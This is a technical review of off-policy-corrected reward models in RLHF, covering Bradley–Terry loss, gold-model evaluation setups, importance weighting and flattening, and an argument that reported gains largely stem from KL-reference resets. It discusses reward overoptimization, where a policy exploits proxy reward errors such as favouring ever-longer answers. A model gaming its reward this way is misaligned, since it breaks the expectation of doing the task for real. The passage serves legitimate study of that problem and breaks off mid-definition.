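# Off-policy-corrected reward models: measured effects on agreement between proxy and gold reward

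## Why reward models lose accuracy during training, and how a gold reward model shows it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models on tasks where quality is a matter of human judgement, which no simple rule can check, such as summarizing a post or replying in a chat. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A well-known weakness is that the reward model learns from human judgements of one batch of responses, then stays fixed while the language model changes.

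Off-policy correction, one proposed remedy, retrains the reward model on the same judgements but gives more weight to those about responses that the language model has become more likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposed it for language models and reported better results than standard RLHF. It is harder to determine how much of that improvement comes from the weighting, and doing so requires a careful definition of "accuracy" for a reward model.

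### From human judgements to a trained policy

The usual training method has three steps. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models that summarize Reddit posts, and many later studies copy their set-up.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, so this step produces the SFT policy.

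Next comes the reward model. The SFT policy writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. (Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources, later policies included. The theory of off-policy correction assumes the simpler case where every labelled response comes from the SFT policy.) The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices: a person picks response A over response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice the person made:

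loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points above the loser, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points below the loser. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all labelled pairs.

In the last step the policy, starting as a copy of the SFT policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the policy trained on

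reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

for a prompt x and response y, where π is the current policy and β sets the strength. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the SFT policy, a measure of how far the policy has moved; its unit is the nat. At β = 0.05, a policy 20 nats away pays one point of reward. The KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model trained, and this second purpose is the one that matters here.

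Researchers disagree about how well the penalty serves that purpose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it acted like stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given KL divergence, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that some recent teams have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model.

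### Overoptimization and its causes

Training a policy against a reward model risks overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained policies against one reward model, using different strengths of KL penalty, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization they became worse than the reward model predicted. At the strongest optimization, its predictions were anti-correlated with what people preferred.

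A reward model that ranks the SFT policy's responses well can misrank those of a later policy. Gao and colleagues give an example with answer length. Suppose the longer answer is always the better one in the training data. The reward model learns that longer is always better, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards ever longer answers, past the point where extra length improves them.

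Ackermann and colleagues make the general argument by comparing two sets of reward model parameters. Training on unlimited labelled pairs from the SFT policy would find θ°, the parameters with the lowest expected loss on that policy's responses. The best parameters for a later policy update are θ*, which have the lowest expected loss on the current policy's responses. On those responses, θ° cannot have a lower expected loss than θ*, and from the second update on it typically has a higher one, a gap that more labelled pairs from the SFT policy would not close.

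The argument holds only if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. A model that could fit the true reward everywhere would do best on both sets of responses at once, and with enough data it would not matter which policy had written them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the human reward generally lies outside what the model can express. That seems a safe assumption for a small network approximating human preferences. But the size of the benefit then depends on how badly the model fits, which the theory does not specify.

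A second cause, which weights do much less to correct, is that the labelled pairs may not determine how to score the new responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task and model size that differed only in their random seeds, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The smallest models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a mean of 65.8 percent and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But their rankings of the policy's summaries diverged as reinforcement learning went on, especially under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. In the length example, a reweighted reward model could learn from a few very long answers among the labelled pairs, but no choice of weights will help if there are none.

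### The importance weight

The weights come from a standard identity in statistics. To estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another, multiply each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. For a labelled pair this ratio, the importance weight, is the probability of the pair under the current policy divided by its probability under the SFT policy. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the human choice appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel, which leaves

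weight = [π(winner) × π(loser)] / [π_SFT(winner) × π_SFT(loser)]

Suppose a prompt has two labelled responses, A and B. The SFT policy generates A with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.01, while the current policy generates A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.04. The pair's weight is (0.01 × 0.04) / (0.02 × 0.01) = 2, so it counts twice as much when the reward model is retrained. If both responses instead had probability 0.02 under the SFT policy and 0.01 and 0.005 under the current policy, the weight would be 0.125, and the pair would count one eighth as much. The weight doesn't depend on which response was preferred, and the labels don't change.

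In expectation, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, but it needs no new responses or labels. This equality holds only if the SFT policy could have produced any response the current policy can produce. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every possible response a nonzero probability, but a finite set of pairs may still contain nothing that resembles the current policy's output.

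The weights also vary far more for real responses than in the example. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. If the current policy gives each token of two 50-token responses a probability 10 percent higher than the SFT policy did, the pair's weight is 1.1 to the power of 100, or nearly 14,000. A few such pairs would far outweigh the rest, so practical versions move the weights closer to one.

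### A gold reward model in place of people

Checking a reward model against people at every stage of training requires many human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a synthetic setup that most later studies of overoptimization have adopted. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then trained a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. Because the gold model's scores count as the true reward in this setup, the researchers could score as many responses as they liked and track how proxy and gold reward diverged. The gold reward rose at first and later fell.

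Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used a gold model to measure how often the proxy reward model misranks responses. They counted a response written by the policy during training as supported if the reward model's training data supported every token in its position. Then they paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the proxy and gold models ranked the two in the same order. The rankings matched 75.91 percent of the time for supported responses, about as often as on the ordinary test set, and 58.10 percent of the time for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so this is close to a direct observation of the reward model losing accuracy. For the same reason, the two groups may also differ in ways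 other than support.

This decline does not always happen. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a run in which a language-model judge supplied the reward for a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and all 25,600 sampled answers were checked against an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The run was short and its questions had definite answers, but the result is a reason to measure the loss of accuracy in each setting before correcting for it.

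Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a gold model, as a stand-in for people, cannot reveal mismatches between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may agree with a gold model more readily than with a person. The gold model's labels are also less noisy than human labels. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, whereas the trained labellers of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers only 77 percent of the time.

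### Why proxy and gold scores cannot be subtracted

The difference between the proxy and gold scores for a single response does not work as a measure of error, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives a pair the scores 3 and 1, adding 10 to both gives 13 and 11, and the loss is still 0.13. Adding a different constant for every prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and differ by any amount on any single response. Eisenstein and colleagues had this problem when they combined several reward models, since the lowest or median score means little if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant. They added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

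These constants are large enough to change which responses are selected. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took each response's score and subtracted the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. They then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of responses across all prompts. On one dataset of rated responses, the subtraction replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses, depending on the reward model.

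Recentring solves part of the problem. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the reference summaries averaged zero, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the same step with human-written demonstrations. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average to zero. One overall shift is enough to compare a reward model's *average* score at different points in training, provided the prompts stay the same, because the constants then add the same amount each time. It does nothing for individual responses. Nor does it settle the scale: when labels never waver, a reward model can often lower its loss just by stretching the distance between winners and losers, so a point of proxy reward and a point of gold reward are different units. (The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* escapes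 all this because its reward is a probability of being correct, which has a fixed zero and a fixed scale.)

### Three measures of agreement

The experiments on corrected reward models measure agreement in ways that remain valid despite these shifts. The most direct measure is policy-sample accuracy, which Ackermann and colleagues define as how often the proxy and gold models rank two responses to a prompt the same way, when both responses are drawn from the current policy. This measure ignores margins, so a near-tie in the wrong order counts as much as a gross mistake. Accuracy may also drop simply because a trained policy's responses have become more alike and harder to rank.

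The 2026 follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues uses the Bradley–Terry loss instead. The current policy generates the responses, the gold model labels them, and the loss measures how well the proxy predicts those labels. It penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Its drawback is sensitivity to scale, since doubling every proxy score changes the loss but not the rankings.

The last measure is the policy's final gold reward, reported either as an average score or as a gold win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model scores the policy's response above the dataset's reference response. This is the outcome developers care about, but it is also the measure least specific to the reward model. Better rankings can raise it, but so can a looser KL penalty or a longer run. The 2025 method retrains the reward model in stages and changes the KL penalty's reference policy at each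 stage, so its final gold reward reflects both changes.

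## Setting up a fair comparison

Ackermann and colleagues published their correction method in July 2025. In theory, the method should retrain the reward model after every policy update, because each one changes the probabilities used to compute the importance weights. That would take far too much compute, so they retrain it only a few times per run. Each time, they also change other parts of the training, so a fair comparison needs a run with the same changes but without the importance weights.

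### The staged procedure

The method works like this:

1. Label pairs of responses from the SFT policy and train a reward model on them, as in standard RLHF.
2. Train the policy against the reward model until it has written k new responses.
3. Compute an importance weight for every labelled pair, using the policy as it now stands.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs, with the weights in its loss.
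5. Make the current policy the reference for the KL penalty, and reset the value network and the optimizer.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after m stages of policy training.

In the main experiments, k is 100,000 and m is 2 or 3. The first stage is ordinary RLHF because the policy has not yet changed, so every weight equals one. A run with m = 2 therefore contains one corrected reward model, and a run with m = 3 contains two.

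Most of the runs use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for step 2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO also trains a value network to predict how much reward the policy will earn, and it makes responses that earn more than predicted more probable. After a change of reward model, the value network and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients are out of date, so Ackermann and colleagues reset both. The new value network predicts poorly for roughly the first 20,000 responses, and they suspect that this is why long stages work better than short ones.

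Moving the KL reference is meant to make the penalty keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, which should be near the current policy after a correction. This assumes the correction works. If the weights barely change the reward model, moving the reference mostly lets the policy move further from the SFT policy.

To get the weights in step 3, Ackermann and colleagues raise the raw ratios to a flattening exponent of 0.001, which pulls them all towards one.

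The first reward model starts from the SFT policy's parameters, but Ackermann and colleagues do not state whether the reward model retrained in step 4 starts there again or continues from the previous reward model. They report that each retraining takes 42 minutes, the same as training the first reward model, plus about 10 minutes to compute the weights. That suggests an equal amount of training but fits either starting point. This matters because a reward model that continues from the previous one has trained on every pair twice as much, and could improve or overfit for that reason alone.

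### The test bed

The main task is the Reddit TL;DR summarization task from Stiennon and colleagues. The SFT policy generated 278,496 pairs of summaries, and a gold reward model labelled them. Ackermann and colleagues chose Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as the gold model, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench among reward models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The same model scores the trained policies on held-out posts.

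The second task uses AlpacaFarm, a dataset of short requests to a chatbot. To save computation, the researchers removed long examples, leaving requests of at most 512 tokens and responses of at most 106. They also merged the dataset's separate splits for fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one training set. This suits the method because the weight formula assumes that the labelled pairs and the policy's new responses answer the same kind of prompts. But the short responses make this setting easier than a real chatbot, since the variance of the weights grows with length.

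The policies come from two families of open models, Pythia (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion). The reward model is normally the same size as the policy, but the 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 1-billion-parameter reward model to save memory. All the proxy reward models are smaller than the gold model, which is consistent with the theory's assumption of an imperfect fit.

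The labels have no noise, as in the set-up of Gao and colleagues. This probably favours weighting, because a reward model that depends heavily on a few pairs is harmed more when some of those pairs are mislabelled.

The 2026 follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues kept the same summarization task, number of pairs and gold model as the 2025 paper. They trained each reward model for one pass over the pairs, starting from the SFT policy. Their Pythia 1B SFT policy has a gold win rate of 17.8 percent, the same as the 2025 paper's average for that model. The two papers are therefore close enough to compare with some care, although the follow-up did not test importance-weighted reward models.

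### Three sampling temperatures

Sampling temperature controls how predictably a language model writes. At temperature 1.0, the model picks each token with the probability it computed. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1.0, these become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05 at temperature 0.7, and at 0.01 the model picks the first token practically every time.

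Ackermann and colleagues sampled the labelled pairs at temperature 1.0, the responses during PPO at 0.7, and the responses for evaluation at 0.01. Their weight formula doesn't include temperature. To match the responses the reward model scores during training, the current policy's probabilities should be computed at 0.7 and the SFT policy's at 1.0. Using 1.0 for both would correct toward a more varied set of responses than PPO produces, while using 0.7 for both would assume the wrong distribution for the labelled pairs.

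The error can be large. Suppose a response has 50 tokens, and each was the likeliest candidate in the example above. The SFT policy is then about 1,100 times more likely to write that response at temperature 0.7 than at 1.0. For a pair of such responses, the factor is over a million, before reinforcement learning has changed a single parameter. So the first reward model is already off-policy at the first PPO update, although every weight in the formula is one. Strictly speaking, then, the weighted loss does not equal the expected loss on the responses that PPO samples. (The flattening exponent shrinks this error too: raised to the power 0.001, a factor of a million becomes 1.014.)

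At an evaluation temperature of 0.01, the gold win rate is computed on something close to the policy's most probable response to each prompt, while PPO improved the average response at 0.7. This mismatch doesn't bias a comparison between methods if all of them are evaluated at the same temperature. However, 0.01 is unsuitable for measuring policy-sample accuracy, which needs two different responses to the same prompt.

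### Five training runs that would isolate the weights

A fair comparison needs five versions of the training run, or arms. All use the same SFT policy, labelled pairs and number of policy samples, and differ only in what happens after the first stage.

| Arm | Reward model after the first stage | KL reference, value network and optimizer | In the 2025 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | The first one | No resets | Yes |
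| Resets only | The first one | Reset at each stage | In part |
| Unweighted retraining | New, from the old pairs with equal weights | Reset at each stage | No |
| Weighted retraining | New, from the old pairs with importance weights | Reset at each stage | Yes |
| Fresh labels | New, from gold-labelled pairs by the current policy | Reset at each stage | No |

Each arm adds one change to the arm above it, so the effect of the weights is the difference between weighted and unweighted retraining. Ackermann and colleagues' main comparison, between weighted retraining and standard training, combines the effects of the resets, the retraining and the weights.

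Two PPO runs tested the resets separately. One moved the KL reference and kept the first reward model, and the other reset only the value network and the optimizer. Both beat standard PPO, the first by much more, but neither matched the full method. No run combined the two, so there is no complete resets-only arm for PPO. The follow-up comes closer because it used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network, so moving the reference covers nearly all the resets. However, the follow-up has no weighted retraining arm for comparison.

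The resets need an arm of their own because moving the reference weakens the KL penalty. For a fixed reward model R, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues apply this repeatedly. If each stage reaches its optimum and the next stage takes that policy as its reference, the exponents add up. After three stages the policy is proportional to π_SFT × exp(3R/β), which is also the optimum of a single stage with a penalty one third as strong. Three stages at β = 0.05 are equivalent in this sense to one long stage at about 0.017, although in their experiments the two produced different gold rewards.

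The same calculation shows why unweighted retraining matters. If the reward model changes between stages, the exponent after three stages is (R₁ + R₂ + R₃)/β, so the final policy is optimal for the *average* of the three reward models, again with a penalty one third as strong. Averaging reward models is a known defence against overoptimization, because a response that exploits an error in one model may not score well under the others. Retraining could therefore help without any weights, by producing a reward model with somewhat different errors. It is hard to guess how different the errors would be. The benefit may be small, because a retrained reward model shares its pretraining with the first one, and in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models with shared pretraining disagreed less.

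Retraining can also change the spread of the scores. If a reward model scores winners and losers further apart, the KL penalty has less effect at the same β, and the policy moves further. Comparing against a model retrained without the weights would control for most of this, provided that both models start from the same parameters and are trained on the pairs in the same order. They would then differ only in how the pairs are weighted.

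The fresh-labels arm shows how much a better correction could still gain. In ordinary RLHF, collecting these labels is the expensive option. Lang, Huang and Li, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, note that repeatedly collecting preferences on the latest model's responses may keep the reward model accurate but makes the system more complicated and harder to optimize. A gold reward model can supply the labels without human annotators, using only computation. There should be as many new pairs as old ones, sampled from the current policy at the PPO temperature of 0.7.

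One of the 2025 baselines, a method from Lang and colleagues, resembles this arm because it retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses, but it creates its own labels. In the version that Ackermann and colleagues built, the policy writes ten responses to each prompt, and a separate language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four members, the method labels one of them the winner and a response from another group the loser. These labels favor the policy's most common answer, which the gold model may not score highest, so a poor result for this baseline would not be evidence against fresh gold labels.

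### Keeping the arms comparable

The first stage is identical in all five arms, so a researcher can run it once, save the policy and start every arm from that copy. This removes much of the random variation between runs, which is considerable. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments with Pythia 1B, the SFT policy's gold win rate had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three random seeds, each with its own SFT policy and labelled pairs. Most of their other results come from a single seed. A shared starting point would also let researchers compare the retrained reward models directly, because all of them could rank the same responses from the same policy.

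The missing arms would not have taken much compute. On the eight A100 GPUs used for Pythia 1B, one stage of PPO took 169 minutes. With a saved first stage, the resets-only arm at m = 2 needs only one more stage. The unweighted retraining arm needs that stage plus 42 minutes to retrain the reward model, about three and a half hours in all. Fresh labels would take more compute, since 278,496 new pairs require 556,992 responses, more than five times as many as the policy generates in one stage.

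Training length needs to match as well. On summarization, standard PPO and the corrected method with m = 3 both ran for 300,000 samples, while the version with m = 2 stopped at 200,000. The main comparison is even in samples but not in total computation, because the corrected run took 653 minutes and the standard run took 549. Most of the extra time went into retraining the reward model, so a comparison with equal computation would run standard PPO somewhat longer.

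Equal treatment is hardest to define for the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.05 for both standard PPO and their own method on Pythia 1B. They later found that 0.03 gave standard PPO a higher gold score, but kept 0.05 because they had not tuned their own method either. However, the best value depends on the method. When they tuned the same model with GRPO in the follow-up, they searched between 0.03 and 0.08 for runs with a fixed reference, and between 0.2 and 0.4 for runs that moved it. Those values do not transfer directly to PPO, which applies the penalty differently, but the gap suggests that a β suited to standard training may be far too weak once the reference moves. Each method should therefore get its own search for β, with the same number of trials, and the comparison should show gold reward at equal KL divergence from the SFT policy as well as at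 the end of training.

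## Checking whether the weights are strong enough to matter

Importance weights can help only if the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace this point to Shimodaira (2000), who showed that unweighted fitting is already optimal, given enough data, when the model can represent the truth.

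### Why more labelled pairs do not remove the error

Suppose a policy writes answers of 20, 40 or 60 words. The judge scores 40-word answers highest and the other two lengths equally low. The reward model can't represent this preference because it can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each extra word.

The SFT policy writes answers of 20, 40 and 60 words with probabilities 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Of the pairs that are not ties, 90 percent compare 20 words with 40, and the longer answer wins. The other 10 percent compare 40 words with 60, and the shorter answer wins. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when 20 extra words add log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points to the score.

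Reinforcement learning then changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The longer answer now wins only 20 percent of the pairs, so the best value is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Labelling another million pairs from the SFT policy would only make the estimate of 2.20 more precise. Importance weighting corrects the value to −1.39 by giving each 20-against-40 pair a weight of 0.22 and each 40-against-60 pair a weight of 8, which turns the 90:10 split into 20:80.

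Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains after such a correction. Let θ̃ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on N labelled pairs, and θ* the best parameters for the current policy. If no weight exceeds W and no pair's unweighted loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L(θ̃) − L(θ*) ≤ 4W·R + W·C·√(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

where L is the expected loss on the current policy's pairs. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random labels on N pairs. For typical models R shrinks towards zero as N grows, and so does the whole right-hand side.

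Both terms are proportional to W because one pair can now move the average loss by up to WC/N, compared with C/N in ordinary training. With 278,496 pairs, δ = 0.05 and a largest loss of 10, the second term is about 0.05 × W. At W = 14 it is 0.72. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 and satisfy the bound, so the bound is useless at that weight. Real weights can be far larger. The weight in the earlier example of two 50-token responses was nearly 14,000. The actual error may be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the theorem provides no useful guarantee for raw weights on whole responses.

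The theorem also concerns only the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues state that training against corrected reward models need not lead to an optimal policy. Their second result is an upper bound on how much worse the uncorrected reward model can be than the corrected one. This bound stays above zero even with unlimited data, which allows for an advantage from correction but doesn't prove that there is one.

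### What flattening leaves of the weights

Long responses make raw weights hard to use. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probability ratios for sequences, explains why with a simplified case in which every step's ratio is independent and follows the same distribution. The average squared weight is then the average squared ratio for one step, raised to the power of the sequence length. If the one-step average is 1.05, the average squared weight reaches about 176 after 106 tokens, and 278,496 weighted pairs carry as much information as roughly 1,600 equally weighted ones.

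Ackermann and colleagues therefore shrink the weights in two ways. If ρ is the raw importance weight of a pair, the weight they use is

w = (ρ / (0.9 + 0.1ρ))^0.001

The denominator uses a mixture of nine parts SFT policy and one part current policy in place of the SFT policy's probability, so the fraction cannot exceed 10. Statisticians call this fraction a relative weight. Raising it to the flattening exponent of 0.001 then pulls it towards one.

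| Logarithm of the raw weight | Raw weight | After the mixture | After the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.905 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000050 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 9.996 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 1.002 |

No pair can have a weight above 10^0.001, or about 1.002, and a pair that the current policy has almost no chance of writing still has a weight of 0.9. In the example with answer lengths, these weights move the best value only from 2.197 to 2.194, while the value needed for the current policy is −1.39.

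Flattening lowers W to 1.002, which makes the error bound usable again. But the bound then applies to the loss under the flattened weights, which is very nearly the loss on the SFT policy's own pairs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flattening brings back some bias and accept it in exchange for lower variance. This trade is normal in statistics, but an exponent of 0.001 removes almost all of the correction.

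Effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this trade-off. Calculating it requires an assumption about how widely the raw weights vary. Here, their logarithms are assumed to follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of −50, which makes the weights average one. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 25 nats per response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), whose code the 2025 experiments build on, reports about 50 and 85 nats for two overoptimized runs with a 1-billion-parameter model.

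Under this assumption, the raw weights reduce the effective sample size from 278,496 pairs to about two, so one or two pairs would determine the reward model. The flattened weights reduce it to 278,468, a loss of 28 pairs.

A high effective sample size is no achievement in itself, because equal weights have the highest one possible and correct nothing. The useful exponents lie somewhere in between. An exponent of 0.1 would leave an effective sample size of about 102,000, and a pair one standard deviation above the mean log-weight would count 7.4 times as much as a pair one standard deviation below it. At 0.001 it counts 1.02 times as much. The right exponent depends on the true spread, which anyone running the method can measure before retraining, as the weights are already computed by then. (Best-of-n selection avoids much of the difficulty, because its ratio for a single response cannot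 exceed n.)

Ackermann and colleagues give a different reason for choosing an exponent of 0.001. In their chatbot experiments each response has 106 tokens, and they say the exponent therefore comes close to taking the geometric mean of the token-by-token probability ratios, which they suggest as a guideline. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens requires an exponent of 1/106, about 0.0094, and a mean over both responses in the pair requires 1/212, about 0.0047. Both are several times larger than 0.001, which would fit a pair with 1,000 tokens in total.

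For the pair with a raw weight of nearly 14,000, a geometric mean would give 1.1, while the formula gives 1.002. The guideline may well be sensible, since it stops the weights from exploding with length, but the main experiments did not use it.

### The exponent sweep as a dose–response test

If the weights cause the improvement, stronger weights should change its size. Ackermann and colleagues ran an experiment that can check this, although they present it as a test of sensitivity to settings. They trained Pythia 1B on the summarization task with each of four flattening exponents, using a single random seed. Every run used no mixture and one corrected reward model (m = 2). The two middle columns below assume the same spread of log-weights as before.

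| Flattening exponent | Weight of a pair one standard deviation above the mean, relative to one below | Effective sample size | Gold win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 1.00 | 100% | Not run |
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 99.99% | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.06 | 99.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 99.0% | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.82 | 91.4% | 72.2% |
| Standard PPO | No retraining | – | 64.4% |

The gold win rate shows no trend across exponents. It is the same at 0.001 and 0.01, and lower at the value between them. The average gold scores follow the same pattern, at −6.88, −7.36, −6.87 and −7.12, against −7.92 for standard PPO. Adding the mixture at 0.001 made no real difference either (74.4 percent), and Ackermann and colleagues call the combination redundant. An exponent of 0.01 is close to the geometric mean for this task, because Huang and colleagues' code generates summaries of up to 53 tokens, so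 a pair has up to 106. Following the guideline therefore gave the same result as using an exponent of 0.001.

Every exponent that Ackermann and colleagues tried improved on PPO. Their conclusion that the choice of exponent has a noticeable effect is doubtful, because the differences between exponents are no larger than those between repeated runs. With the same exponent and mixture, Pythia 1B reached 74.4 percent in this experiment and 68.6 percent in another single-seed one. Standard PPO also differed between the two, at 64.4 and 59.6 percent, so some of the variation comes from the starting point and would not affect comparisons within the sweep. The sweep had only one run per exponent, which is too few to measure the remaining variation.

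The flat response matters because a small correction to the loss should have an effect roughly proportional to its size. When the exponent is small, a pair's weight is roughly one plus the exponent times its log-weight. The weighted loss is then the ordinary loss plus a small correction, and raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.01 makes that correction about ten times as large. If the correction at 0.001 raised the gold win rate by ten points, the larger correction should visibly change the win rate again, up or down.

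There are two other possible explanations. The benefit might reach its ceiling at some exponent below 0.001, but weights that differ by a couple of percent seem too similar to produce the full benefit. Alternatively, the higher variance of stronger weights might cancel the gain from better targeting. That would be more plausible if the effective sample size had collapsed, but under the assumed spread it stays above 90 percent throughout.

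The simpler reading is that most of the gain does not depend on the weights. The four runs average 72.7 percent and show no trend with the exponent, so that average is also the natural guess for an exponent of zero, which would mean retraining without weights. This remains a guess because that run is missing, but it is plausible because Ackermann and colleagues later raised the same model's gold win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent with reference resets alone.

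### Whether the networks ignore the weights

Importance weights sometimes have no effect on what a neural network learns, which would also make the response flat. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs. After enough passes over the data, this effect vanished for most of the weights they tried, even when they mislabelled 5 percent of the training images. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes a smaller replication with the same outcome.

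Weights can lose influence during training because of the shape of the loss. When a network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin z, the logistic loss is about e^(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(z − log w)). The weight therefore acts like a fixed shift in the margin, 5.5 points for a weight of 256. If the network can get every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by widening all the margins, and the fixed shift matters less and less. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same shape, with the score difference as the margin. Under the flattened weights of the 2025 study, the largest upward weight shifts the margin by 0.002 points.

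Later work narrowed the conditions under which weights fade. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear models that the weights have no effect on the final solution when the model can separate the training examples perfectly. The weights still affect how training reaches that solution, and they still determine the solution on any examples that the model cannot separate. Wang and colleagues attributed the fading to the exponential tail of the loss. When they replaced it with a tail that falls off more slowly, the weights kept their effect even in networks that fit every training example. In their theoretical analysis, the weights that worked well were close to the cube of the ordinary ones, which is the opposite of flattening them.

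The weights' effect probably doesn't fade in reward models, because their training is so short. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs for a single pass over the labelled pairs, as did Huang and colleagues. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the three or four that people usually use to fine-tune BERT. Even if each retraining in the 2025 method continued from the previous reward model, the total would be only two or three passes.

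Reward models of this size also seem unable to separate their data that quickly. Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with human choices on 62.8 percent of validation pairs. Agreement with a gold model's labels should be higher, because human labels are noisy and those summaries came from many different policies. But a single training pass is unlikely to bring it near 100 percent.

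With short training, the weights therefore have their full effect, which is very small at an exponent of 0.001. Short training also complicates the original argument for using them, because a reward model that has seen each pair once may make mistakes from undertraining as well as from being too small to represent the gold model. More training or more data could fix the first kind of mistake, and importance weights can help only with the second.

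## Measuring reward model accuracy on policy samples

The weights in the 2025 experiments were so close to one that a corrected reward model may rank responses almost exactly as an unweighted one does. Measuring both models' accuracy on policy samples could settle this without training another policy, since this requires only a saved policy, the gold model and the reward models being compared.

### Definition and procedure

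For a proxy reward model R, a gold reward model G and a policy π, policy-sample accuracy is

accuracy(R, π) = E[ 1{ sign(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)) = sign(G(x, y₁) − G(x, y₂)) } ]

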